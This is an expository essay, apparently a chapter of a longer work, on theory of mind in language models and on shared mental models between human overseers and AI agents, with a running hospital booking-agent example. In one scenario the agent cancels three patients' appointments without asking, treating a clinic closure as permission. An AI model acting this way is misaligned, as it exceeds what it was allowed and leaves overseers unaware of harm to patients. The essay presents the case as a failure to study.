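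The models might also have memorised the stories. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the psychologist Michal Kosinski therefore had an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write forty new tasks. GPT-4 passed, but large models sometimes failed altered versions. In one, a mislabelled bag is transparent, so the character can see what is inside. A later analysis attributed many of these errors to poor knowledge of the physical world, because a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. Such a model might be able to represent beliefs and still attribute the wrong one. This partly defends its theory of mind, but a supervisor would face the same wrong prediction.

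In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o's answers came from a single working theory. In one story, Jason stands beside a box, about 50 steps from a basket. Each holds fruit that he may or may not like. The researchers varied his beliefs, his tastes and the actual contents, and asked GPT-4o which container he would open. Its predictions agreed best with a formal model of human reasoning that combined beliefs, desires and costs.

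They then moved the story to a film festival, where a screening in 5 minutes replaced the box and one in 90 minutes replaced the basket. A general theory should produce matching answers in both versions, but the correlation between GPT-4o's predictions in the two versions was only 0.48. When it had to infer mental states from actions, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs and 0.18 for desires. Its inferences were also inconsistent with its predictions. For example, it might infer from Jason's choice that he liked action films, but not predict that choice when told he liked them.

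The result for desires is worrying for an agent that has to work out what its overseers want. But walking 50 steps and waiting for a later film are different inconveniences, so some difference between the stories may be reasonable. The AI was also compared with a formal model instead of with people's own answers to both stories. Muchovej and colleagues tested only one AI model, a version from May 2024. They expect other AI models to perform similarly but leave the question open.

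Evidence from newer models is more favourable. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk. The employer, a program that adapted to the player's expectations over 150 rounds, chose whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned an average of 26.6, which was not significantly different from people's earnings. In a version of rock, paper, scissors, it adjusted its depth of reasoning to the opponent and did better than people, who had three seconds to choose.

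In the inspection game, GPT-4.1 earned 18.5 with ordinary instructions and 27.8 when it had to predict the employer's move first and choose on that basis. This fits Riemer and colleagues' finding that a model may fail to connect its predictions to its actions. But DeepSeek's earnings also rose, from 18.0 to 25.1, although its predictions were no better than chance, so high earnings are not clear evidence that a model understood its opponent. The games also rewarded outplaying an opponent, whereas an agent under human control has to serve its overseer's reasons.

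Cuzzolin reports that most researchers remain sceptical about theory of mind in language models. In *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI*, Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues (2025) argue that these models match patterns in text and lack the bodily experience from which people learn about each other. They also argue that effective collaboration doesn't require AI to have a theory of mind, relying largely on one experiment in which giving an agent this ability did not significantly improve team performance, while people's understanding of the agent did matter. *DPMT*'s results suggest that a model of the partner can help in some tasks.

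Even if Yin and colleagues are right, open-ended agents still need information about people. They accept that AI systems build statistical models to predict human behaviour, and deny only that this amounts to human understanding. The booking agent can do without human understanding if its statistical model makes it respond correctly when the supervisor's reasons change. Team performance doesn't show whether it does, because a team can score well while the agent ignores one of the person's reasons. For example, the hospital's early figures would have looked excellent because every slot was full, even though the slowest patients were still waiting.

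## What does "mutually compatible" add to two accurate models?

An agent with an open-ended job and its overseers need models of each other. Property 2 also requires these models to be "mutually compatible". It isn't obvious what this adds if both models are accurate, since two accurate maps of the same town, for example, are already compatible.

### Who is driving?

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a failure in which the driver and the car each represent the other as driving. This is one of four possible combinations.

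| | Software represents the car as driving | Software represents the driver as driving |
|---|---|---|
| Driver believes the car is driving | The car drives | Nobody drives |
| Driver believes she is driving | Both try to drive | The driver drives |

The fault lies in the relation between the two models, since neither belief is dangerous on its own. A driver who believes the car is driving is safe if the software also represents the car as driving, and in serious danger if it doesn't. Someone who examined only the driver or only the software couldn't tell whether anybody was steering.

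The car in their main example could easily produce this mix-up. It can complete a whole trip by itself, but the driver has to stay alert and take over when the car alerts her with an on-screen message and a loud sound. The car doesn't monitor her state. If the software treats her as in control as soon as the sound plays, but she mistakes the sound for a seat-belt warning, neither she nor the software is driving.

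### What "shared" means in research on teams

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also call compatible representations "shared", a term from research on how expert teams coordinate with little talk. In 1993 the psychologists Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse brought together early work on shared mental models in teams. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, summarise these models as knowledge that members share about the task, such as its goals, procedures and equipment, and about the team, such as its roles and each member's expertise.

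Researchers have since used "shared" in at least three senses:

- *Identical.* Jonker, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2011), in *Compositionality of Team Mental Models in Relation to Sharedness and Team Performance*, take it to mean that members have equivalent models. In American football, for example, the other side will probably intercept the ball if the players don't all know the quarterback's plan.
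- *Overlapping.* *Evaluating shared mental model measures* describes models as shared to the degree that their contents overlap, so a team can share a lot or a little.
- *Complementary.* Members know different things that fit together. Lindley and colleagues point out that people with different expertise can coordinate, and even disagree, as long as they understand their differences well enough.

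For human control, the two models mostly need to complement each other and agree on a few points. A firefighter doesn't need to know the details of the injuries an ambulance crew is treating, as Jonker and colleagues observe, and telling everyone everything would take far too much communication. *Shared mental models and task decomposition* (2022) adds that unnecessary overlap can overload a team with information and make it perform worse. Likewise, the hospital supervisor doesn't need to know the order in which the booking agent searches for free slots, but she and the agent need to agree on who approves a cancellation.

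The task determines which points need identical answers. Jonker and colleagues tested this with teams of three software agents that had to fetch coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver six of them in a set order. The agents couldn't see each other or any block outside their current room. One team didn't communicate, one reported where blocks were, one announced which block each agent was going for, and one did both.

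The team that shared both kinds of information finished fastest. When the sequence repeated some colours, sharing either kind alone helped about equally. When all six colours were different, sharing only one kind was no better than sharing nothing. One suggested explanation is that two agents going for the same colour waste less effort if the team needs that colour twice. This was a small pilot with no human participants, but it shows that sharing only one kind of information can help in one task and be nearly useless in a very similar one.

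### Comparing answers to the same questions

Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Vermeulen (2011), in *Shared mental models*, give a formal definition of sharedness. It starts from a set of questions *Q* that the team's models should be able to answer. A group of agents **A** shares a model *M* to the extent θ if each member *A* has a model *M*_A for which

1. SO(*M*, *M*_A, *Q*) = 1, and
2. Agr(*M*, *M*_A, *Q*) ≥ θ.

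SO is "subject overlap", which is 1 when the two models address the same questions. Agr is the extent to which they give the same answers. The definition depends only on the answers, so it can compare a person with a program even if they store knowledge in completely different ways.

The definition compares each member with *M* rather than with the other members. *M* could be one member's own model, a written procedure or the list of correct answers, and the choice greatly affects the result.

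### Ten questions about a booking agent

Suppose the hospital's eye and skin departments each have a supervisor and a booking agent. Testers put ten yes-or-no questions to all four. In the table, bold marks a wrong answer.

| Question | Correct answer | Eye supervisor | Eye agent | Skin supervisor and agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May the agent move appointments without asking? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
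| Does closing a clinic give permission to cancel its appointments? | No | No | **Yes** | No |
| Does the agent text patients on Sundays? | No | **Yes** | No | No |
| Does a blank priority code mean "routine"? | No | No | No | **Yes** |
| Can every patient receive texts? | No | No | No | **Yes** |
| Is an interpreter there every afternoon? | No | No | No | **Yes** |
| May a consultant close her own clinic? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
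| Does the deputy take over during leave? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does a patient's "yes" confirm the new time? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do urgent patients get the first free slots? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The eye supervisor and her agent are each right on nine questions, but they agree on only eight. Their disagreement about Sundays hardly matters, since at worst she expects a few replies on Monday morning that don't come. Their disagreement about closing a clinic is serious. When a doctor falls ill, the supervisor closes his clinic, which has twelve patients. The agent finds new times for nine of them and cancels the other three, treating the closure as permission to do so. The supervisor knows that the agent should ask before cancelling, so when no request arrives, she concludes that all twelve patients have new appointments. Nobody has checked the three cancellations, and one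 of those patients needed urgent treatment to save his sight.

If the supervisor had made the same mistake as the agent, the pair's models would have been less accurate but more compatible. She would have been right on only eight questions. But she would have expected the closure to cancel appointments, so she would have had a reason to go through the list before closing the clinic, and the patient would probably have been safer.

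In the skin department, the supervisor and the agent agree on all ten questions and are wrong on three. They work together without surprising each other, but both treat a patient with a suspected melanoma as routine because her priority code is blank. Comparing their answers would never reveal the problem, whereas the same comparison in the eye department identifies the two questions that need checking.

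The formal definition can express both results. Agreement here means the share of questions that two models answer the same way. If *M* is the list of correct answers, the eye department shares it to the extent 0.9 and the skin department to the extent 0.7. If *M* is whichever model the pair shares best, the eye department still scores 0.9 but the skin department scores 1. The ranking reverses because the first calculation depends on accuracy and the second only on agreement within the pair. "Appropriate" and "compatible" therefore need separate tests, since the eye department would pass only the test for "appropriate" and the skin department only the test for "compatible".

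These scores treat all questions as equally important. Jonker and colleagues propose dividing a model into parts and giving each part a weight *w* for its relevance, with the weights adding up to 1. If the question about closing a clinic gets half the weight and the other nine questions share the rest, the extent to which the eye department shares the correct answers is

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 8/9 ≈ 0.44.

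The first term is 0 because the agent's answer to that question is wrong, and the 8/9 comes from the supervisor's mistake about Sundays. The new score is a much better warning than 0.9. But the same weights raise the skin department's score from 0.7 to 0.83, because they make its mistake about blank codes count for less. Whoever sets the weights has to know where the harm is likely to come from, and nobody in the skin department knows that.

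*Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 23 studies of human teams, covering 1,511 groups. It reports that measures of a whole team usually capture how similar its members' mental models are, not what those models contain. Teams with more similar models performed better, whatever method the researchers used.

One likely reason is that people who have trained for the same job mostly agree on things that are true. But an AI system may agree with its overseer because it has learned the overseer's prejudices. If the hiring software has done this, its agreement with the employer about an applicant is poor evidence that either is right.

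DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus also found that only methods that recorded how people connected the things they knew, rather than just listing separate facts, predicted how team members worked together. One such method is to ask people to rate how closely each pair of tasks is related. Testers at the hospital should therefore also ask about sequences, such as what happens to the patients after a clinic closes and who does each step.

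### When one party knows about the disagreement

A *second-order belief* is a belief about what the other party believes. Jonker and colleagues include such beliefs in their account of team models. If Arnie and Bernie are teammates, Arnie's model of Bernie contains what Arnie thinks Bernie can do and what Arnie thinks Bernie believes about the team.

Second-order beliefs can make a disagreement harmless. If the eye supervisor knows that the agent treats a closed clinic as permission to cancel, she can check the list first or correct the agent. It would also be enough for the agent to represent that she expects to be asked, provided it then asked her. Only one side needs to detect the disagreement, but that side must also have the time, means and authority to act on it. For example, a driver who realises only at the last second that the car has handed control to her may still crash.

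Problems can return when each side adjusts for what it knows about the other. Suppose the supervisor wants appointments to last 20 minutes, and the agent adds 5 minutes to whatever length she gives it. She knows this, so she asks for 15. But the agent has inferred from her corrections that she asks for 5 minutes less than she wants, so it adds another 5, and the appointments last 25. Each has learned something true about the other, yet the appointments are still 5 minutes too long, just as they would have been if she had asked for 20.

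It is better for the two sides to settle the matter openly. When one pilot takes over from another, he announces that he has control and the other pilot confirms it. Each then knows who is flying and knows that the other knows. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest that an AI system could also use its behaviour to test whether a person is aware of its intentions before it commits to a decision. For example, the eye agent might announce that it will cancel three appointments at noon and wait to see whether the supervisor opens the list. It shouldn't treat her silence as consent, though, which would repeat the mistake she made when she took the agent's silence as good news.

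Language models may be bad at this kind of checking. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shaikh and colleagues in which models produced fewer of the clarifications and acknowledgements that people use to establish mutual understanding, and seemed to presume that it already existed. Newer models may do better, but Lindley and colleagues also cite work from 2025 and 2026 in which models failed to ask clarifying questions, or cleared up an ambiguous word but missed a deeper disagreement about the task.

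Designers shouldn't try to remove every disagreement. Lindley and colleagues distinguish *productive difference*, where the parties believe different things but can still coordinate, from *harmful misalignment*, where their beliefs lead them to expect incompatible things of each other. If the supervisor thinks a patient will turn up and the agent estimates he probably won't, each estimate is a check on the other. An agent that adopted all her opinions would be easy to work with, but it would repeat her mistakes, as in the skin department.

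### What can anyone measure?

Lindley and colleagues separate human mental models, machine representations and the observable compatibility of action, to be careful about what it means for an AI agent to "understand" something. Testers can study all three, but with different degrees of confidence.

People can describe what they believe, but asking them may change what they believe. If a tester asks the eye supervisor whether closing a clinic gives permission to cancel, the supervisor may start to wonder whether it does. Lindley and colleagues make a similar point about their own interviews, citing a review of 88 studies that concluded that drawing out someone's mental model can influence it.

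Machine representations are harder to measure, partly because it isn't clear what to look for. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) reports that few experiments have tried to quantify shared models between people and AI systems, and attributes this partly to the difficulty of defining an AI's mental model. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022) also says it is unclear how researchers should quantify these shared models. Testers can ask a booking agent the ten questions directly, but language models don't always act on the answers they give, so a correct answer about cancellations is only weak evidence that the agent will ask before cancelling.

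The two parties' actions are the easiest to observe. Staff could use a copy of the booking system to close a clinic that has more patients than there are free slots elsewhere, then count how many of the cancellations somebody checked. This test would catch the problem in the eye department without anyone having to decide what the agent "believes".

The test can also miss problems. The skin department would pass because its actions fit together, and the eye department would pass if the staff only tried clinics where every patient could get a new time. A failed test doesn't show whose model to correct, so the staff would still need to question the supervisor and inspect the agent's instructions.

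Programs can help find where people's mental models diverge. Lindley and colleagues describe a 2021 demonstration in which Seo and colleagues did this by applying Bayesian inference to people's actions in simulated healthcare scenarios. The method needs a model of the task and of how each team member chooses actions, so, like the methods for inferring goals, it is limited by the accuracy of its assumptions about people.

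Another option is to have the agent ask the questions. Lindley and colleagues followed a small scientific team whose agent asked them structured questions, one at a time, before it began an analysis. Three members once gave three different answers to the same question. Members of a different team, which did machine-learning research, believed they were pursuing the same objective but interpreted it in subtly different ways, and often didn't notice until their next meeting. These studies covered four and seven people, so they can't establish how common such hidden disagreements are. They do suggest that asking each colleague the same specific question is a better test of agreement than asking them whether they agree.

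Testers should be wary of substituting trust for any of this. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* also reports that people trust an artificial teammate more when they have a better shared model with it. But the skin supervisor would probably trust her agent completely, because it has never surprised her.

### Is compatibility just accuracy under another name?

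A sceptic could say that compatibility adds nothing once both models are accurate and complete. This is correct for any question that both models answer, because two true answers to the same yes-or-no question must be the same. Correcting the eye agent's one mistake would also remove the dangerous disagreement. It would be wrong to fix the disagreement by teaching the supervisor the incorrect answer, even though that would make the two models compatible.

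Accurate beliefs about a situation don't always settle who will act. Suppose a patient cancels and an appointment slot opens. The supervisor and the agent both see it, both have permission to fill it, and each knows that the other knows this. They may still promise the slot to two different patients, or each may leave it for the other. They need a rule, such as "the agent fills every slot that the supervisor hasn't reserved", because neither has a false belief to correct.

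The sceptic can reply that a complete model would include what the other party is about to do. The objection then succeeds, but only because "complete" now includes compatibility. The reply also doesn't help the two parties at two o'clock. The supervisor and the agent each choose based on what they expect the other to do, so until they have a rule or a habit, there may be no settled choice for either model to represent accurately.

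In practice, neither model will be complete. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect designers to decide which aspects of the work each party should represent, and those decisions can leave gaps. The supervisor's model may cover everything she needs about staff and hospital policy, and the agent's model everything it needs about slots and messages, while neither covers who writes to patients without a mobile phone. Both models could be accurate and detailed enough for their intended jobs, and those patients would still hear nothing. In the formal definition, this is a failure of subject overlap, which testers will find only if somebody included that question in *Q*.

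Compatibility can also disappear after a successful test. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) deals with one cause, an update that doesn't match what users have learned to expect. The hospital should reuse its list of questions whenever the agent or the supervisor changes. The most useful questions are about steps that exactly one party must take, such as checking a cancellation, because an accident can happen if each side does its own part correctly but believes the step belongs to the other.

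## How does each side's model change the other's?

The hospital's list of questions compares two models at a single moment, but each model also helps to shape the other. The supervisor words her instructions to suit what she believes about the booking agent, and the agent infers what she wants from those words. The agent's actions then change what she believes about it, which affects her next instructions. A mistake on either side can therefore grow over repeated exchanges, or the other side's response can correct it.

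### Instructions for an imagined reader

People often choose their words by imagining how a listener will take them. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) connects this with the Rational Speech Acts framework, in which a speaker simulates how the listener would interpret each possible remark before choosing one. If the speaker's model of the listener is wrong, the remark she chooses may mislead the listener.

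In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals, all heavy users of AI, to describe a project that would take several months. Each spent 20 minutes writing for a human colleague and 20 minutes writing for an AI system. The researchers described the system as competent and based on the latest models of the time, such as GPT-5. The descriptions averaged 346 words for the AI and 175 for the colleague.

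All the participants specified in detail what the AI should produce, and many told it when to stop and report. One designer assumed that an AI would "steamroll right ahead", so he required a daily update on what it had learned and what it would do next. He added that it could otherwise explore as widely as it liked. Nobody wrote this permission for a human colleague, because they took that freedom for granted.

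The designer's extra sentence guards against an agent reading tight instructions as a wish for less initiative. Petridis and colleagues did not run any of the instructions, so their study can't show how often agents make this mistake. But an agent that reasons about what people want could easily make it.

Suppose the supervisor gives the booking agent forty lines of steps for rearranging a clinic. She may want the agent only to follow the steps, or she may also want it to point out problems they don't cover. The agent starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. If it assumes that people write such a list with probability 0.8 when they want only the steps followed, and 0.2 when they also want problems pointed out, it will raise its probability that she wants only the steps followed to 0.8.

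Now suppose the agent allows a 0.7 chance that she expects AI agents to press ahead regardless, and that people who expect this write a long list with probability 0.9 whatever they want. The overall probability of a long list is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87 if she wants only the steps, and 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69 if she also wants initiative. The probability that she wants only the steps falls to

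0.87 / (0.87 + 0.69) ≈ 0.56.

The list is now very weak evidence of how much initiative she wants. To work this out, the agent needs a second-order belief about how she expects it to behave. It must still follow her steps even when it is unsure what she wants, but it has good reason to ask whether she wants to hear about problems.

If the agent doesn't ask, the misunderstanding can reinforce itself. The agent stops mentioning problems that the list doesn't cover, such as a patient whose priority code is blank. The supervisor gets no warnings, concludes that the agent has no judgement, and writes sixty lines next time. Each side's mistaken model leads it to act in ways that seem to confirm the other's.

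Petridis and colleagues describe a similar pattern among users in general. Developers tune models to follow instructions, users learn to give direct commands, and both sides come to expect work to start as soon as a request arrives. Yet the participants wanted an AI that would question an unclear plan before starting. Their low expectations may have been accurate for the models they knew, and the study can't show whether their instructions were too restrictive. Petridis and colleagues expect some of the detail in these instructions to become unnecessary as AI systems get better at inferring intent.

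### Mutual theory of mind

Wang and Goel's framework of *mutual theory of mind* describes this kind of loop. Yin and colleagues summarise it as three elements, interpretation, feedback and mutuality, that repeatedly shape one another. At the hospital, the agent might interpret the supervisor's reversal of a booking as a wish to keep patients with their own doctors. Its next booking gives her feedback about how it understood her. The process is mutual because she interprets that booking in turn, and both revise their models.

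Each side therefore needs to know something about the other's model of it. *Expedient Assistance and Consequential Misunderstanding* (2024) explores mutual theory of mind through invented stories about future AI agents. According to the paper, mutual theory of mind adds three things to ordinary models of another party's knowledge and skills: the person understands what the AI knows about her, the AI represents the person's mental model of it, and each can update its model as they interact.

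A supervisor can't correct an agent's belief about her if she doesn't know it exists. Suppose the agent has recorded that she dislikes early appointments, when she only objected to them for one doctor who was recovering from an illness. If she can read the record, she can correct it in a sentence. Otherwise she has to guess the cause from a series of odd bookings. The agent's information about her also tends to grow. A survey in Alon, Barnby and colleagues' *ToM4AI 2025* (2025), a volume of workshop papers, cites research that used probes to read users' characteristics from a language model's internal activity. The probes averaged 80% accuracy on real conversations and became more accurate as conversations went on.

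### Does it help an agent to model its partner?

In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in a video game. A person and an agent made burgers in a kitchen with narrow aisles and had to fill orders before they expired. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small language model. One version regularly wrote a short description of its partner, for example that the person dealt with the most urgent orders first, and used it to choose its actions and messages. The other version had no such description.

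The researchers kept data from 68 participants, who played three rounds with each version without knowing how the two differed. They grouped the participants by who could send messages, and compared each person's best score with one version to their best score with the other.

| Who could send messages | Average best score, agent without a partner model | Average best score, agent with a partner model |
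|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.75 | 165.00 |
| Only the agent | 168.53 | 169.71 |
| Only the person | 175.59 | 168.53 |
| Neither | 177.22 | 180.83 |

The partner model made no significant difference to the score in any group. But when the agent had a partner model, people agreed more strongly that the agent understood them, by about a third of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.336). They also agreed slightly more that they understood the agent (*d* = 0.177).

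In a preliminary test with a fixed program as the partner, the agent averaged 136 with its partner model and 115.5 without it. Perhaps the benefit disappeared with people because people adapt too, and make up for an agent that doesn't. However, the test had only ten games for each version, and the scores varied so much that the difference could be due to chance.

These results are a reason to measure team performance separately from the sense of being understood. Participants tended to think the agent understood them when it complemented their actions and didn't repeat their work. That is reasonable evidence of understanding in a kitchen where both players can see everything. The hospital supervisor sees much less, so an agent whose bookings happen to suit her may make her feel understood even if it has missed one of her reasons.

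Teams in which both sides could send messages did worst. They scored low with both versions of the agent, so the partner model doesn't explain the result, though Yin and colleagues take this kind of result to suggest that pretending an AI has a theory of mind could hinder collaboration. Participants said that messages added to their workload, and most of those who could send them sent fewer than one per game on average. A supervisor arranging next month's clinics has more time to write messages than someone cooking under time pressure.

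### What people bring to the exchange

People also differ in how well they judge what an AI needs from them. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who worked on problems with and without a language model. They estimated each person's ability to solve problems alone and with AI separately, adjusting for problem difficulty. People who were better at inferring and adapting to others' perspectives did better with AI, but not alone.

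Northeastern University gives examples of how this affected what people wrote. Some participants typed "Help me answer this question" without including the question. Others said they were bad at maths and wanted an explanation suitable for a twelve-year-old. The second kind of request gives the AI a better model of the person. According to Riedl, the AI then writes a better answer, which the person can build on.

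Riedl and Weidmann also found that moment-to-moment changes in a person's perspective-taking influenced the quality of the AI's responses. This makes it less likely that the result merely reflects fixed differences between people, such as general intelligence. GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23, but these gains are weak evidence about the loop. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) points out that comparing people with and without AI can't separate what a person and an AI achieve jointly from answers the AI simply supplies.

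A person's idea of an AI may also depend on her needs and personality. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) examines mind attribution, which means treating someone or something as having mental states. The researchers had language models play both user and assistant in 23,400 conversations. They gave most of the simulated users one of 13 characteristics, and varied the assistant's social style and whether it remembered facts about the user.

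On average, nine of the 13 characteristics raised the share of messages in which the user treated the assistant as having a mind. The largest increase, 13.4 percentage points, came from a description of someone anxious about attachment. The assistant's style barely changed this share, and its memory raised it only with some of the models that played the user.

If people behave like the simulated users, an agent may be unable to correct a user's idea of it just by changing its tone. But a language model playing an anxious person may reproduce patterns it learned about such people, and the results varied with the model that played the user. The measure also counted phrases such as "What do you think?", which people may use out of habit, and excluding them cut the effect of attachment anxiety by about half. Yan and colleagues present their results as hypotheses to test with people. The assistants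 differed in style and memory but not in competence, so the simulation doesn't show how seeing an agent succeed or fail would change someone's beliefs.

### How often do language models check?

One question can correct both models. If the booking agent asks whether "leave no gaps" includes the slots kept for emergencies, the supervisor's answer tells it what she wants, and the question itself shows her that the agent lacked this information. Researchers call such questions *grounding acts*, a term that also covers following up and acknowledging what someone has said.

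*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, a 2023 preprint by Shaikh and colleagues, examines how language models presume understanding. The researchers gave models the same context as people in a conversation, then compared what each wrote next. The models' turns were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain grounding acts, such as checking or acknowledging something. The researchers suspected that training models to act directly on commands had caused part of the gap.

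The models in this study are now several generations old, so the figure is a poor guide to what current agents do. People are also part of the problem. Lindley and colleagues cite 2026 research in which people gave AI models infrequent, low-quality feedback, which leaves an agent little to learn from even if it responds to feedback.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) therefore classifies the grounding acts of both people and models, separating those that build common ground from those that address a possible failure or resolve an ambiguity. Testers at the hospital should make the same distinction, because an agent that replies "Understood" to every message would do well on a count of acknowledgements without ever finding out what the supervisor meant.

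### Adapting to a person and staying predictable

An agent that learns from its supervisor changes the behaviour she has learned to predict. This creates a trade-off, because the better the agent fits her wishes, the less her past experience may help her predict what it will do. Suppose she reverses several bookings for one doctor's patients, so the agent stops offering those patients earlier slots. This may be what she wanted in the cases she saw, but she still believes the agent offers earlier slots to everyone, so she won't check whether that doctor's patients are waiting too long.

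Adapting can also make an agent easier to predict. If the supervisor tells it to stop texting on Sundays, she expects it to stop, so she would predict its behaviour wrongly if it never adapted. In the kitchen experiment, participants who could send messages reported that the agent with a partner model followed their instructions and that its behaviour was easier to understand.

Whether the person can foresee the agent's change matters most. Zhang and colleagues found that people looked for two kinds of pattern in the agent's behaviour. Some looked for fixed sequences, such as one action always following another, which break when the agent changes its routine. Others looked for a division of labour, for example expecting the agent to cook the beef because they were chopping the lettuce. This second group might find an adaptive agent easier to predict, as long as it kept taking the jobs they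 left.

Lindley and colleagues cite earlier research on joint work which held that people and machines must be able to observe, predict and direct each other. This suggests a compromise for the hospital in which the rules about permissions and when to ask stay fixed, but the agent can freely adapt smaller things, such as the wording of texts. If it infers a lasting preference about who gets which slots, it tells the supervisor, who can reject the change. The agent will then adapt more slowly and send her more messages, but she will know which rules and scheduling preferences it is following.

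### When an update breaks what people have learned

A software update can change an agent's behaviour overnight, even if nobody asked it to adapt. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* gives the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it with elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and she doesn't know about the change.

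The paper measures this problem with a *compatibility score*, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

C(*h*₁, *h*₂) = Σ A(*x*, *h*₁(*x*))·A(*x*, *h*₂(*x*)) / Σ A(*x*, *h*₁(*x*)).

Suppose the hospital tests an old version of its booking agent, *h*₁, and a new version, *h*₂, on the same 100 cases. A is 1 if a version's answer to case *x* is right and 0 if it is wrong.

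| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 72 | 8 |
| Old version wrong | 18 | 2 |

The old version is right on 80 cases and the new one on 90. Both are right on 72 of the same cases, so the score is 72/80 = 0.9. If the supervisor had learned to trust the agent wherever the old version was right, she no longer checks the eight cases that the new version gets wrong.

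Even with a score of 0.9, her experience of the old version is useless here for deciding what to check. The new version is right on 90% of the cases the old one got right (72 of 80) and 90% of those it got wrong (18 of 20), so it is equally likely to fail in either group. If she checked the 20 cases that used to go wrong, she would still miss eight of the ten remaining mistakes.

To test how such updates affect people, the researchers had online workers play a game in which they decided whether boxes were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer and was right 80% of the time. Its errors followed a pattern that players could learn, such as always being wrong about blue squares. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for working out the answer without Marvin.

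Halfway through 150 rounds, some players got a version of Marvin that was right 85% of the time. These teams did better than teams that kept the less accurate version, unless the update added new kinds of error. Then they did worse, because players had to relearn when to trust Marvin.

The payments made this result more likely. For a player who knew exactly when Marvin was wrong, the update was worth an extra 0.2 cents a round, or 15 cents over the remaining 75 rounds. Accepting Marvin's answer just once when it was wrong cost 16 cents, more than that entire gain. An update that improved accuracy much more, or one in a setting where mistakes do less harm, could be worth the disruption.

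Low compatibility also occurred outside the game. The researchers trained programs to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The new versions were all better overall, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. This was a large increase in training data, so smaller updates may reduce compatibility less.

Developers can train a new version to avoid new mistakes by adding a second penalty to the usual one. The total is *L* + λ·*D*, where *L* is the ordinary penalty for errors and *D* repeats that penalty only for cases the old version got right. A larger λ makes the new version more compatible but eventually less accurate. In the researchers' tests, the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, while very high compatibility could reduce it much more.

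Users rely on different cases, so the most useful update may differ between them. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapted the method to individual users and generally got a better balance between accuracy and compatibility. The gain ranged from about 4% for some users in one dataset to about 60% for another. Personal versions also make oversight harder, because two supervisors with different versions can't assume that what one has learned about the agent is true of the other's version.

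### Drift in long-running work

An update can also leave behind instructions that people wrote for the old version. The supervisor's forty lines of steps, for example, may tell the agent how to avoid mistakes it no longer makes. Even if the software stays the same, instructions can go out of date because the situation changes. Suppose that during a transport strike, the supervisor tells the agent not to give early appointments to patients from out of town. The strike ends and she forgets the rule, but the agent keeps following it. Months later, she sees that these patients are waiting longer. She mistakes the effect of her old rule for a fault in how the agent handles travel, so she gives it more instructions about travel.

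Lindley and colleagues use the term *coordination continuity* for how far people and agents keep a workable basis for acting together as the work goes on. They studied it in three settings during 2026. The scientific team with the question-asking agent kept notes, definitions and specifications in a store that both people and agents could use. Much of the discussion that led members to agree took place around the agent session and never entered the agent's context. When they handed work to a colleague, the agent's code often showed what had been done but not why.

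The machine-learning research team's interpretations diverged between meetings, and members reported that agents made this worse by producing more work than any one person could understand. The agents also could not check their output against a shared account of what the team intended.

The third setting was the researchers' own shared environment, which they called the Assembly. Its agents looked first at files containing the team's goals and specifications. The team often changed its thinking in meetings without updating these files, so an agent could be working faithfully towards a goal the team no longer held. The newer reasoning was often in the Assembly too, among 186 meeting transcripts, but there was so much material that it was hard to know what an agent was relying on.

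Lindley and colleagues describe the process as build, act, drift and rebuild. People and agents first establish enough common ground to act. Their actions then change the situation, and they start to interpret it differently. If this drift turns into harmful misalignment, they have to rebuild enough common ground for the next step. The stages can overlap, since people often repair small misunderstandings as they work.

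Keeping more records doesn't prevent drift. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which files of background information made agents more expensive to run without generally improving their success. People and agents also need to be able to check a record's status, such as whether a goal is still current, whether a later decision has replaced it and who accepts it. The strike rule would have been much less harmful if the agent had also stored the rule's date and the reason for it.

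Checking the status of every record before every action would take too long. Lindley and colleagues therefore recommend rebuilding at *consequential moments*, when an action depends on something that may be out of date and a mistake would spread or be hard to undo. The booking agent wouldn't need to ask about the strike rule before sending a reminder, but it should ask before using the rule to rearrange a month of clinics. A change of supervisor is another such moment, because the deputy may not know why the rule exists.

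The researchers used all three settings to develop their account of drift, so the same cases can't also be used to test it. A hospital could test it by giving half of its temporary rules an end date, after which the agent must ask whether the rule still applies. It would then count how many outdated rules affect patients in each half. In the strike case, the agent would learn by asking that the supervisor's wishes had changed, and the question would remind her why patients from out of town had been waiting.

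## When does an AI's model of its overseers weaken their control?

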